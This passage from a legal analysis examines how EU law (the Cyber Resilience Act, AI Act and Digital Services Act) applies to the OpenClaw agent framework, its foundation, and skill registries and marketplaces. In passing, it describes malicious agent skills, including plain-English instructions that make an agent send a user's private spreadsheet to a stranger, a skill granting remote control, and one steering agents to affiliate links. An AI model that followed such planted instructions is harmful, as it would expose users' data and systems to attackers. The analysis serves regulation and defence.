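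Ordinary companies can be stewards too. If a company builds a free programming library, uses it in a product it sells and also publishes it separately, it is the manufacturer of the product and the steward of the library. Likewise, a company that publishes paid and free editions of its software is the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. An individual who publishes both editions is the manufacturer of the paid one and has no duties under the Act for the free one. OSADL's statement that a steward cannot also be a manufacturer is true only for a single piece of software.

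### What a manufacturer owes

Before release, a manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, design it to meet the Act's security requirements and document how it did so. It then carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the product complies and adds the CE marking, the label for products that meet EU rules. It must keep this paperwork for at least ten years.

After release, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Its security updates must stay available for at least ten years. The manufacturer must tell users the date on which support ends and give them a way to report flaws other than through a chatbot. It must also give them its name and contact details, so the anonymous seller in case C could not comply and stay anonymous. If the product does not comply, the manufacturer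 must correct, withdraw or recall it.

Under Article 13(5), manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they use components from others, including free software that nobody has placed on the market, so that no component undermines the product's security. They can check whether a component gets regular updates, look it up in vulnerability databases or run their own tests. If they find a flaw, they must report it to the component's maintainer, fix it in their own product and share any fix they have written for the component.

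Article 14 adds a duty to report attacks. It applies when a manufacturer learns of an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows an attacker has already used. The manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a second, more detailed notification. Once a fix is available, it has 14 days to send its final report. Severe incidents, such as a break-in that lets an attacker add malicious code to the product, have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notification. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

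The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Under the Commission's test, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need to keep their own evidence.

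Manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026, even for products already on the market. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines for serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the software vendor noze's guide, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Authorities cannot fine small firms for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but can fine them for other breaches.

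### What a steward owes

The first of Article 24's three paragraphs requires a steward to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and good handling of vulnerabilities. The policy must cover how the project documents and fixes vulnerabilities, and it should promote voluntary reporting and the sharing of information about vulnerabilities with other open-source developers. It can take into account what kind of organisation the steward is.

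Article 24 requires a steward to have a policy, whereas a manufacturer has to deliver a secure product. If OpenClaw contained a serious flaw, the steward would need a process for dealing with it, but Article 24 does not set a deadline for the fix or require five years of updates.

Article 24(2) requires stewards to cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, when those authorities want to reduce a risk from the software. If an authority sends a reasoned request for the policy, the steward must supply it in a language the authority can easily understand.

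Article 24(3) extends some of the manufacturer's reporting duties to stewards. How many apply depends on what the steward does for the project, and the European Commission's draft describes three levels of support. Stewards that only manage a project's brand, write its governance rules, organise events or collect donations have no duty to report to ENISA. If a researcher tells them about an exploited flaw, they should tell the maintainers.

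Stewards that run a project's infrastructure, for instance by hosting its code or generating its signing keys, must also report severe incidents and tell users about them. Signing keys let users check that a release is genuine, so it would be a severe incident if an attacker stole them and could send out malicious updates. Stewards that also provide engineers, for instance to review code or manage releases, must report exploited vulnerabilities as well.

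| What the steward provides | Exploited vulnerabilities | Severe incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Branding, governance, events or fundraising only | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Infrastructure as well | No duty to report | Report those that affect its infrastructure, and tell users |
| Infrastructure and engineers | Report those it becomes aware of | Report those that affect its infrastructure, and tell users |

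Neither Orrick's nor the Cybersecurity Coalition's account of the final guidance mentions these levels, but the main steps follow from the Act itself. Under Article 24(3), the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities applies "to the extent" that stewards are involved in development, and the duty to report incidents applies to the extent that incidents affect systems the steward provides for development. The two conditions are independent, so a foundation that employs engineers but keeps everything on someone else's servers would have to report exploited vulnerabilities but perhaps very few incidents.

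The draft goes further than the Act in one respect. It expects stewards with engineers to tell users about exploited vulnerabilities where appropriate, but Article 24(3) requires stewards to inform users only about severe incidents that affect the stewards' own systems.

It is also unclear whether the reporting deadlines apply to stewards. Article 24(3) applies paragraphs 1, 3 and 8 of Article 14 to stewards, but the 24-hour and 72-hour limits are in paragraphs 2 and 4, which it does not mention. Those paragraphs set out how to make the reports, so the limits probably apply to stewards too. A steward could still argue that they bind only manufacturers, because the paragraphs refer to "the manufacturer".

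### When stewards must start reporting

Stewards' reporting duties may have begun on 11 September 2026, along with those of manufacturers, or may begin on 11 December 2027, with the rest of Article 24. Sorena, a compliance vendor, gives the earlier date in its FAQ because Article 24(3) refers to Article 14. Recital 126 offers some support for this reading, because it gives the September date for "the reporting obligations" on exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents without limiting them to manufacturers.

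Stewards' duty to report probably starts on 11 December 2027. Article 71, which sets the start dates, brings forward Article 14 but not Article 24. Article 14 binds only manufacturers, so stewards have no duty to report until Article 24(3) applies. Recitals can help interpret these articles but cannot override them.

No court has ruled on this, so a cautious foundation could report now. But it risks little by waiting, because Article 52, which lets authorities order stewards to correct a breach, also doesn't apply until December 2027.

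### Orders without fines

Authorities cannot fine a steward for any breach of the Act. The original text of Article 64(10), which Hannes Snellman reproduces, mistakenly exempted stewards only from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9. The largest fines are in paragraph 2, which covers breaches of Articles 13 and 14, as Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties* shows. A steward that failed to report an exploited flaw could therefore have faced them. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) corrected this by changing "3 to 9" to "2 to 9". Recital 120 adds that member states should not impose other financial penalties on stewards instead.

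An authority can still order a steward to correct a breach of Article 24. It could make a foundation write a missing policy or improve a poor one, but not redesign the software, because the order covers only the steward's own obligations. Authorities have much stronger powers over manufacturers and can have a product withdrawn or recalled.

If a foundation ignored an order, the authority could not fine it. Pressure would more likely come from companies that use the software, since a project without a security policy makes their own due diligence harder.

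### Voluntary attestation

OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* explains that stewards are not allowed to put the CE marking on the software they support. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on that marking when checking a free component. If fifty companies build on OpenClaw, each may have to run much the same checks.

Article 25 lets the Commission set up voluntary attestation programmes to reduce this duplication. Developers, users or other third parties could have free software assessed against some or all of the Act's requirements. Under recital 21, manufacturers that use the software could start and pay for the assessment, which would move the cost from volunteers to the companies that profit from their work.

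The Commission would first have to adopt further legislation, and the details were still under discussion in 2026. An Eclipse Foundation working group's mailing list (2026) shows meetings in May on attestations and due diligence. Agent frameworks will be difficult to attest because they change quickly and an assessment would not cover the skills users add later.

### OpenClaw before and after its foundation

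Before the Foundation existed, Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw as an individual and controlled its releases. The draft guidance gives a closely matching example, in which a developer publishes free software under their own name and accepts voluntary donations, including from three companies that use it in their products. The developer has no obligations under the Act, but the companies must exercise due diligence. Steinberger would likewise have had no obligations even if the whole Act had applied at the time, as long as he didn't monetise OpenClaw.

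The OpenClaw Foundation is almost certainly a steward. It is a legal person, and its American charitable status should satisfy the condition that all earnings go to non-profit objectives. It supports the project with paid staff. Companies build products on OpenClaw and contribute developers or money to it, so the software is intended for commercial activities. The Foundation calls itself a steward, but its duties would be the same if it used another word.

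The Foundation has six engineers, so from December 2027 it will probably have to report exploited vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. Its duty to report incidents depends on which systems it runs for the project. OpenClaw's code is on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, so a break-in there would not be an incident on the Foundation's own systems.

The Foundation can still be a steward while Steinberger controls technical decisions, because the Act's definition requires lasting support rather than final say over releases. Its status would be harder to determine if Steinberger made those decisions on behalf of OpenAI. If OpenAI in effect published and controlled OpenClaw, OpenAI could be the responsible party, and its role would depend on whether it monetised the software. The Foundation's account of its own governance suggests that OpenAI does not have that control.

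The Foundation is American, but the Act's definition of a steward does not require it to be based in the EU. The Act also specifies where manufacturers without an EU office should send their reports, with the country that has the most users as the last resort. Enforcement is harder, because an authority that cannot impose a fine has little leverage over a non-profit on another continent.

### A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw

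Suppose a German company sells accountants a desktop assistant built on OpenClaw. The company is the manufacturer of the assistant and has all the duties in Articles 13 and 14. It isn't responsible for whether OpenClaw on its own complies with the Act, but it must handle vulnerabilities in the whole assistant, including the parts that came from OpenClaw. If the Foundation ran out of money, the company would still have to support its customers for the rest of the five years.

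The company would also have to report OpenClaw's flaws to the project and share any fix it writes. The Cybersecurity Coalition had worried that the Commission would prescribe a fixed format for this, but the final guidance allows companies to use established channels for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Orrick reports that software usually falls outside the Act if customers only have remote access to it, such as through a web browser. If the customer installs an app that needs the company's servers to work, the app is a product and those servers count as part of it. Two companies could therefore sell nearly identical agents with the same access to a customer's inbox, and only the one that supplies an installer would be a manufacturer. Other EU security rules cover cloud providers, but mainly those of medium size or larger.

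### The foundations' objections

Open-source groups have worried about the Act since its early drafts, when the meaning of "commercial activity" was vague enough to threaten ordinary free projects. According to *EU CRA*, a blog post on the final compromise, lawmakers responded by clarifying that supplying free software without monetising it isn't commercial and that the Act does not apply to contributors.

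The later objections concern stewards. heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the new role raised questions about what it means in practice and which obligations it brings. A working group at the Eclipse Foundation wrote a white paper to answer them. The group also collected comments on the draft guidance for a joint submission to the Commission, as Rico announced in *CRA Guidance Package Feedback*.

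An organisation might become a steward by accident. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support, but the final guidance does not. Under the draft, a foundation that hosts many projects may have no duties for those it does not systematically support, or those that do not depend on it to survive. A company that lends a project a server for a few months should therefore not count as a steward, but nobody has said how much support would make it one.

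The guidance also fits some projects poorly. In *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, Nilsen describes CPAN, the main archive of Perl software, as having no natural centre. Individual maintainers publish there, and several independent projects run the archive together. Nilsen asks what happens if an organisation systematically supports software it does not publish. The draft describes the steward as the publisher in several places, although the Act's definition mentions only support. The Linux Foundation likewise warns that the steward rules may not fit projects hosted by an individual or by a community without a legal entity.

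Neither Orrick nor the Cybersecurity Coalition reports a change on this point in the final guidance. The Act's wording should prevail, so an organisation could be a steward of software that others publish. This would include some supporting bodies that the draft guidance seems to leave out. It would not cover communities without a legal entity, because no organisation exists to hold the duty.

### One developer with millions of users

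Under the Act, an individual whose software has millions of users can have no duties, while a foundation with ten staff has to write policies and report attacks. The guidance confirms this. Only legal persons can be stewards, and an individual who publishes free software without monetising it is outside the Act. Neither rule depends on the number of users. The Act has stricter rules for "important" products, including some that could disrupt a large number of others, but these only affect how a manufacturer proves that its product complies.

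Legal form can therefore matter more than scale. If the individual published the same software through a one-person company, the company could be a steward, even though the risk to users would be the same.

There are good reasons to spare individual maintainers a steward's duties. Many are unpaid, and some would probably stop publishing if an authority could send them demands. The difference in treatment is also smaller than it looks, because a steward's duties are light and carry no fines. Those duties are unlikely to stop a successful project from setting up a foundation, which brings donations and paid staff.

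The Act also relies on companies that build open-source software into their products. If an individual maintains a small library that companies use this way, those companies must check it and fix its flaws, which gives their products' users some protection. Users of an agent framework such as OpenClaw get much less of this protection because they install it directly on their own computers, often with no company in between. If one person still ran OpenClaw and attackers were exploiting a flaw in it, nobody would have a duty under the Act to warn those users.

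An individual developer's duties under the Act increase most sharply when they start to charge. A developer could give a free edition to millions of people without having any duties to them under the Act. If the same developer sells a paid edition for €5, they become its manufacturer, even if only a hundred people buy it. They must then complete a conformity assessment and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be in use for less time.

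## Whether a skill is a product and a registry its distributor

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software, but a skill may be only a page of English text, and a registry may only store it for others to download. If a skill isn't software, its publisher has no duties under the Act, even if the publisher charges for it.

### Are plain-language instructions computer code?

The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code", but it does not define computer code. The European Commission's March draft describes two kinds, and the Act covers both. Machine code is binary instructions that a processor executes directly. Source code is instructions in a programming language, which a computer has to compile or interpret before running them.

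A skill with a Python script therefore contains software. The file format doesn't matter, since in one of the draft's examples a company is responsible for source code it licenses to a customer as a text file. The final guidance treats programs that run on the user's device as products, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that these include browser extensions. A skill with scripts is much like a browser extension, because users install it to give a larger program new abilities.

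Text-only skills are harder to classify. The best argument for calling them software is that they control a machine. An agent reads SKILL.md and acts on it, much as an interpreter reads a script and runs it. The law firm BCLP, in *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, reads the definition as covering all code that lets someone give orders to a computer. The Act's purpose also favours a broad reading. Recital 9 warns that attackers can use a minor product to get into a larger system, and lists files among the possible ways in. An English instruction that makes an agent upload a private spreadsheet to a stranger harms the user as much as code that does the same.

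Many text-only skills also include some code. The instructions in todoist-cli explain a curl request, and a complete curl command is shell code. The draft excludes sample code that is part of a tutorial or training material, and the publisher could argue that this exclusion applies. But a skill includes commands for an agent to run, rather than to teach a person who then decides what to type.

The main counterargument is that the draft's definition of source code requires a programming language, and English is not one. A programming language has fixed rules for what each instruction does. A model may follow the same English sentence differently on two occasions, or ignore it, so nobody can fully test a skill without the model that will read it. BCLP's broad reading doesn't avoid this objection, because it still requires a piece of code.

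A broader definition would also be hard to limit. Agents read emails, web pages and manuals, and sometimes follow instructions in them. If text became computer code whenever a model might act on it, the text of a restaurant's booking page would be software. A court could limit the definition to text that someone packages for an agent to load, which would include skills and exclude web pages. That limit would be sensible, but the Act defines software by what it consists of rather than its purpose. A court might also hesitate to impose a manufacturer's duties and fines on a publisher who could not have known from the Act's text that they applied.

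The Act therefore probably does not cover text-only skills, but it does cover skills with scripts if someone places them on the market. Neither cyberresilienceact.eu nor Orrick reports anything in the final guidance about instructions for a language model. The Commission may publish further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the EU's AI Act, and that would be a natural place to settle whether such instructions are covered.

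The answer makes no difference to most publishers, because a free skill that nobody monetises is outside the Act either way. It matters for paid skills and for free skills that lead to a paid service. Publishers of those skills have an incentive to replace a script with an English description of what it does and let the agent write the code on the user's machine. The user would face at least as much risk, but the publisher might no longer have any duties.

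Plain-language instructions can still matter as part of another product. A company that sells an agent with built-in skills must assess the security of the whole agent, including what it does when it follows those instructions.

### Can adding a skill be a "substantial modification"?

Even if a skill isn't a product, it changes an agent that may be one. Whoever substantially modifies a product and supplies the result can become its manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial doesn't depend on its size. In one of the draft's examples, adding a "remember me" option to a login screen is a substantial modification because the manufacturer had not assessed the risk that someone would steal the stored login tokens. In another, an app for organising emails and documents starts to profile its user and decide by itself which content to suppress.

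The draft's suggested test is whether a change gives attackers new ways in, makes new attacks possible, or makes known attacks more likely or more harmful. Many skills would do at least one of these. For instance, the RADAAR plugin lets an agent publish posts in the user's name.

However, the draft does not treat a new function as a substantial modification if the manufacturer foresaw and assessed it from the start. Its example is a messaging app that launches with one-to-one chats and later adds group chats, as its risk assessment had anticipated. Loading skills is a central feature of agents such as OpenClaw and Codex. A company that sells such an agent must assess its reasonably foreseeable uses, including installing skills from strangers. If the company has done this properly, an ordinary new skill does not substantially modify the agent; otherwise, the company's own assessment is at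 fault.

The rule also applies only to someone who supplies the modified product. A user who installs a skill on their own laptop supplies nothing, and the skill's publisher supplies the skill but not the agent, so neither becomes the agent's manufacturer. The rule doesn't apply to OpenClaw itself, because the rule concerns changes made after a product has been placed on the market, and the free version has never been placed on the market.

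A consultancy that added a bookkeeping skill to a commercial agent and sold the two together would be in a different position. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the final guidance, anyone who assembles components into a new product and markets it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole. Someone who only modifies an existing product is responsible for just the modified part, if the change does not affect the security of the whole product. Few skills would meet this condition, because a skill normally acts with all of the agent's access, though confining the skill in a sandbox would help it do so.

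The Act therefore deals with user-installed skills mainly through the company that sells the agent. That company must design the agent on the assumption that some skills will be carelessly written or malicious. If the agent is free and nobody monetises it, no manufacturer has this duty.

### Why a free registry is not a distributor

A distributor is someone in the supply chain, other than the manufacturer or importer, who makes a product available on the market without changing its properties. Although users get their skills from a registry, the registry is a distributor only if it supplies the software in the course of a commercial activity. Prighter's *Recital 20*, which reproduces the relevant part of the Act's preamble, shows that "the sole act of hosting" products on open repositories does not make them available on the market.

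Without this rule, free registries could hardly operate. A distributor has to check that each product has a CE marking, but most free libraries have none because nobody has placed them on the market. A registry that counted as a distributor might have to remove most of what it hosts.

Example 28 in the Commission's draft applies the rule. A developer publishes a free library on a public package repository, with a donation link, and a manufacturer builds the library into a product. The manufacturer must exercise due diligence, but neither the developer nor the repository has any obligations under the Act. The number of people who download from the repository is not a factor in the example.

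The accounts of the final guidance by Orrick, Addleshaw Goddard and the Cybersecurity Coalition do not mention Example 28, so it is unclear whether the final text kept it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, that text still says that sharing open-source code on a public repository is generally not placing it on the market. Dropping the example would probably not change the outcome, because recital 20 is part of the Act and the guidance cannot override it.

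The example concerns an unpaid individual's free library, so it does not cover repositories that also carry commercial products. It also does not rule out that the repository's operator is a steward of particular projects. Hosting can be part of a steward's support, but a registry that merely stores tens of thousands of strangers' skills does not ensure the viability of each one.

### What would make a marketplace a distributor

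A marketplace becomes a distributor when it supplies products as part of a business. The clearest sign is a commission on each sale, followed closely by including skills in a paid subscription. Recital 15 also mentions providing a software platform to monetise other services. That passage is mainly about manufacturers, but recital 20 uses the same phrase, "commercial activity", for hosts. An AI company whose directory makes its paid agent more attractive could therefore count as a distributor even if every skill is free.

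The hard case is a hobbyist's free script in a company's directory. If only the host's activity counts, the company is supplying the script commercially. But under recital 18, supplying free software that its own manufacturer does not monetise is not a commercial activity. The recital 18 reading seems better, because otherwise the company would have to ask the hobbyist for a CE marking that the hobbyist has no duty to provide, and would probably delist the script. If the skill's publisher is a manufacturer, recital 18 offers no such protection, and whether the supply is commercial depends on the marketplace's own business.

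A store's own software can also be a product. Example 8 of the draft describes a free, open-source marketplace app through which users can buy goods or services. The app counts as being on the market because its publisher uses it to make money. A company with a downloadable skill store could likewise be the manufacturer of the store app, whatever its responsibility for the skills.

Article 20 sets out what distributors must do from 11 December 2027. Before supplying a product, they must check that it has the CE marking and that the manufacturer has provided its contact details, instructions, the end date for support and a declaration of conformity. If information they hold gives them reason to believe the product breaches the security requirements, they must not supply it until the breach is fixed. If they learn of a vulnerability later, they must tell the manufacturer. They must also make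 sure non-compliant products are corrected, withdrawn or recalled, and alert the authorities if the risk is significant. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

Distributors don't have to test products themselves, but a marketplace that scans its listings learns more about them and may have to act on what it learns. ClawHub's own review rated more than a third of its skills "suspicious". If ClawHub were a distributor and those skills were products, it would have to decide which of the ratings gave it reason to believe that a skill was non-compliant. A marketplace that never scanned would face this question less often, which gives operators a reason to scan less.

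Some marketplaces could have heavier duties than a distributor. A marketplace based in the EU would be an importer if, in the course of its business, it were the first to supply an American publisher's product there. It would then have to ensure that the publisher had carried out the conformity assessment. A marketplace that sells a skill under its own name becomes the manufacturer. Anthropic's "Verified" badge probably does not make Anthropic the manufacturer, because the plugin still appears as its publisher's work.

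### The five cases under the Cyber Resilience Act

The hobbyist in case A has no duties under the Act. The skill is probably not software, and even if the hobbyist added a script, they would still have no duties as long as they didn't monetise the skill.

The company in case B is a manufacturer because its skill contains scripts and leads users to a paid service. The Act may also cover part of that service, since servers that an installed product needs count as part of the product. Recital 11 gives the example of a mobile app that relies on the manufacturer's programming interface, and a skill that schedules posts through its publisher's servers is very similar. Giving away a small package of scripts could therefore make the company's servers subject to the Act's security requirements. If the company published only written instructions for reaching the same service, it might avoid both manufacturer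 status and those requirements.

The anonymous seller in case C is a manufacturer, and must reveal their identity, if the file contains a script. Orrick reports that separately sold modules of a larger product count as products themselves, so the seller could not argue that the skill is merely part of the buyer's agent. If the file contains only English, the Act probably does not apply, even at a high price. A website that sells the scripted version for a commission would probably be a distributor, since recital 20 protects merely hosting software, not selling it. The website would then have to refuse a skill with no named manufacturer. This duty is probably the Act's most useful tool against anonymous sellers, because an authority can find the website more easily than the seller.

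The non-profit in case D is not a distributor, even if its free registry has millions of users. It can host the company's skill from case B without checking for a CE marking. The company remains responsible, but users may download a non-compliant product that the non-profit had no duty to check. If the non-profit began to charge for prominent listings, its position would be less certain. Recital 18 allows non-profits to develop free software without engaging in commercial activity, but it doesn't cover distributing other people's commercial products.

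The AI company in case E is the manufacturer of any agent it sells for installation on users' devices. It is probably also a distributor of commercial skills that users download from its directory, because it does more than host them. It approves each listing and uses the directory to support its own product. It is probably not a distributor of free skills from hobbyists. Skills that run only on the company's servers are generally outside the Act, unless they support a function of a product on the user's device.

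### The AI Act's exemption for free software

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. Whether something is computer code does not determine whether the Act applies, and most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for.

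A running agent meets this definition, but a framework on its own may not, because the model makes the inferences and the framework acts on them. Under Recital 97, a model becomes an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. OpenClaw supplies nearly all of those components and needs only a connection to a model, so an authority would probably treat it as an AI system. A bare library for building agents looks more like a component. A skill makes no inferences, so it is at most a tool or component.

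Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under Article 5's bans on practices such as social scoring, or are subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. The last exception is the most likely to affect a general-purpose framework. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A restaurant employee who receives a booking request from an OpenClaw agent may not know that it came from an AI, although the agent's owner does.

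The Foundation could argue that it isn't a provider because the AI Act, like the Cyber Resilience Act, ties placing on the market to commercial activity. But a provider can also be someone who "puts into service" a system by supplying it directly to a professional user for first use, and the definition of putting into service does not mention commerce. Businesses download OpenClaw too, so the Foundation would be unwise to rely on its non-commercial status alone.

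### When a skill gives an agent a high-risk purpose

The AI Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. If an employer installs a free skill that ranks CVs, an agent that had a general purpose now has a high-risk one. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

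The employer is the obvious candidate, because it decides to use the agent for hiring. But the article also covers any "other third party", which could include the skill's publisher. The publisher could argue that they only offered a file and never changed anyone's agent. This argument is stronger for a general skill that summarises documents than for one advertised as a recruitment tool. A free licence would not help the publisher, because the exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

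Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The duty does not apply to suppliers who make their tools or components public under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Every skill on ClawHub has such a licence, so the hobbyist in case A doesn't have to sign such an agreement, and the provider must work out for itself how the skill behaves.

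The exemption is less secure for the company in case B. Under recital 103, the exceptions for free software do not cover components that their supplier monetises, including through related services. A free skill that depends on a paid account seems to fit this description. The anonymous seller in case C has no exemption unless the skill also has a free licence, and even then the price probably rules out the exemption. In practice, a company that needs a signed agreement will have to find another supplier.

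Under Recital 103, merely offering components through an open repository does not count as monetisation. The registry in case D faces little legal risk under the AI Act regardless, because the Act's distributor duties concern high-risk AI systems and a registry of skills does not supply whole systems. The company in case E has duties as the provider of its agent and its models, but listing other people's skills adds few, if any.

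Article 50's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the high-risk duties from the same date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Commission's proposal for these amendments did not change the free-software exemption or Article 25(4).

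### Do product safety rules for marketplaces apply?

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, gives online marketplaces duties of their own. They must register with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products. They have two working days to comply when an authority orders them to remove a dangerous listing, and three working days to deal with safety complaints from others.

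It is uncertain whether these duties cover standalone software. The regulation defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, without mentioning software, and its rules mostly suit physical goods. But Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies parts of the regulation to products with digital elements, which include software, for risks that the Act does not cover. This suggests that lawmakers thought software could be a product under the regulation.

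The marketplace duties do not cover free registries on either reading, because the regulation defines an online marketplace as a service through which consumers conclude contracts with traders for the sale of products. The website in case C could qualify if the anonymous seller is a trader. Even then, the regulation would fit a paid skill that unlocks a front door or gives the wrong dose of a medicine much better than one that steals passwords, because its purpose is to protect consumers' health and safety.

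## The Digital Services Act's tiers applied to skill marketplaces

Free registries are largely outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they only host other people's software. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) does regulate hosting, along with services that pass on information for others. Its definition of illegal content includes information "irrespective of its form", so a skill written in plain English is treated the same as one with scripts.

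The Act sorts services into tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. A marketplace's tier depends mainly on what it does with skills and how many people in the EU use it, though small operators are exempt from some duties.

### What each tier adds

The lowest tier covers every intermediary service, from internet providers to web hosts. The Act applies to an American operator if a significant number of its users are in the EU or if it targets people there. A website does not meet this condition merely because Europeans can open it.

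Every intermediary must name contact points for authorities and users, and its terms must explain how it moderates content, including any automated decisions. An operator without an office in the EU must also appoint a legal representative there and publish that representative's name and address. Small operators are not exempt. The duty to appoint a representative may be the Act's most useful one for a registry like ClawHub, whose operator is hard to identify, because a regulator would at least know where to send an order.

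A free registry probably still counts as an intermediary, even though the Act covers only services "normally provided for remuneration". The payment can come from someone other than the user, and the European Commission has already applied the Act's top tier to Wikipedia, which a non-profit runs largely on donations.

The second tier is for hosts, which store information at the request of the people who provide it. Under Article 16, a host must let anyone report illegal content electronically. A good notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location and usually includes the sender's name and email address. The host must decide without undue delay and tell the sender the result. ClawHub's security page directs people who find a flaw in a skill to the skill's publisher. Referring malware reports to the publisher would not satisfy Article 16, so a registry also needs its own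 reporting channel.

Under Article 17, a host that removes a skill, hides it or bans its publisher must give the publisher its reasons. It must also state the facts it relied on and whether software made the decision. The duty applies even when a skill breaks only the host's own rules, which matters because scanners flag many legitimate skills.

A skill directory may not be a host if it collects skills from GitHub on its own initiative, because no publisher has asked it to store anything. It is also unlikely to be a search engine, since the Act's definition requires a search of, in principle, all websites or all those in one language. A directory of millions of skills could therefore fall outside both categories, unless publishers can also submit skills to it.

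An online platform is a host that also spreads users' content to the public at their request, as any open skill marketplace does. The Act makes an exception for minor features that cannot technically work without a larger service, such as the comments section of an online newspaper. An AI company's claim that its skill directory is such a feature of its agent would look weak, because skills are an important way to extend an agent and many also work in other companies' agents.

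Platforms must give people at least six months to challenge moderation decisions free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise how those challenges are decided. They must also take part in out-of-court dispute settlement, suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content, explain how they rank listings and publish their EU user numbers every six months.

The next tier covers platforms on which consumers can conclude contracts with traders. Its main rules are Articles 30 to 32, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Before a trader can offer anything, the platform must collect the trader's name, address, payment details and proof of identity, and make its best efforts to check them. It must show buyers the trader's name and contact details. If it later learns that a product was illegal, it must warn every buyer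 from the previous six months whose contact details it has. Such a warning could have helped people whose computers were still infected when ClawHub deleted the ClawHavoc listings, but the duty covers only purchases.

The top tier is for very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" of their service, including the spread of illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, and take measures to reduce them. They pay for an independent audit and a share of the Commission's supervision costs. They must also give approved researchers access to data. If ClawHub were in this tier, those researchers could use this right to request the archive of skill files that it used to keep public.

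| Tier | Marketplaces covered | Main duties added | Small operators exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | All that store skills for others | Contact points, EU representative, clear terms, annual moderation report | Only from the report |
| Host | All that store skills for others | Channel for notices, reasons for removals | No |
| Online platform | Those open to the public | Complaints, dispute settlement, published user numbers | Yes |
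| Platform for consumer sales | Those where consumers contract with traders | Identity checks on traders, warnings to buyers | Yes |
| Very large online platform | Those with 45 million EU users a month | Risk assessment, audit, data for researchers, supervision fee | No |

### When a skill is illegal content

Content is illegal under the Act if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, either in itself or "in relation to an activity". The Act creates no offences of its own, so anyone who reports a skill has to point to some other law.

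Most malicious skills are easy to classify as illegal content. Directive 2013/40 requires member states to criminalize breaking into computer systems and distributing programs intended mainly for that purpose. The calculator skill that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine is a clear example of such a program. A text-only skill with instructions for an agent to send a private spreadsheet to a stranger may not be a "program" under the directive, but it is still illegal content because it serves an illegal activity, the theft of data.

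A carelessly written skill is different, because no general law forbids a hobbyist from publishing bad instructions. The Roku skill that could take commands from strangers is dangerous but probably lawful. A registry could remove the skill under its own rules, but Article 16 would not oblige the registry to treat a complaint about it as a notice of illegal content.

The Cyber Resilience Act will complicate this from December 2027. Recital 12 of the Digital Services Act lists the sale of "non-compliant" products as an example of illegal content. If the company in case B published a skill with a serious security flaw in its scripts, the listing could be illegal because the company is a manufacturer, while a hobbyist's free skill with the same flaw would remain legal.

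Registries would often be unable to tell whether a skill without a CE marking needs one. Under Article 16(3), a notice gives a host knowledge of illegality only if a diligent host could recognise the problem "without a detailed legal examination". A missing CE marking is easy to see, but whether the skill needs one depends on whether it contains code and whether its publisher monetises it, and a host would have to investigate both.

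Over-privileged skills are usually lawful, since they work as described. They can still break a more specific law, for instance if the publisher collects more personal data than the task requires. The skill that steered users' agents towards links that earned its publisher a commission might breach consumer law on hidden advertising, if the publisher was acting as a business.

### Is a free download a consumer contract?

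The rules on consumer sales apply only if a platform lets consumers conclude "distance contracts" with traders. A trader is anyone acting for purposes related to their business or profession, so a hobbyist who gives away a skill is not one. This leaves open whether a company's free skill involves a distance contract.

The Act takes its definition of a distance contract from the Consumer Rights Directive (Directive 2011/83). That definition does not mention a price, which suggests that a free contract could qualify. However, the directive's rules apply only if the consumer pays or provides personal data beyond what the trader needs to supply the product or comply with the law. A court could read the same limit into the Digital Services Act, although the Act refers only to the definition.

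There also has to be a contract. Under ClawHub's MIT-0 licence, the publisher asks for nothing in return, and whether downloading a skill on these terms creates a contract depends on national law. A download that requires no payment, account or personal data is probably not a consumer contract under the Act.
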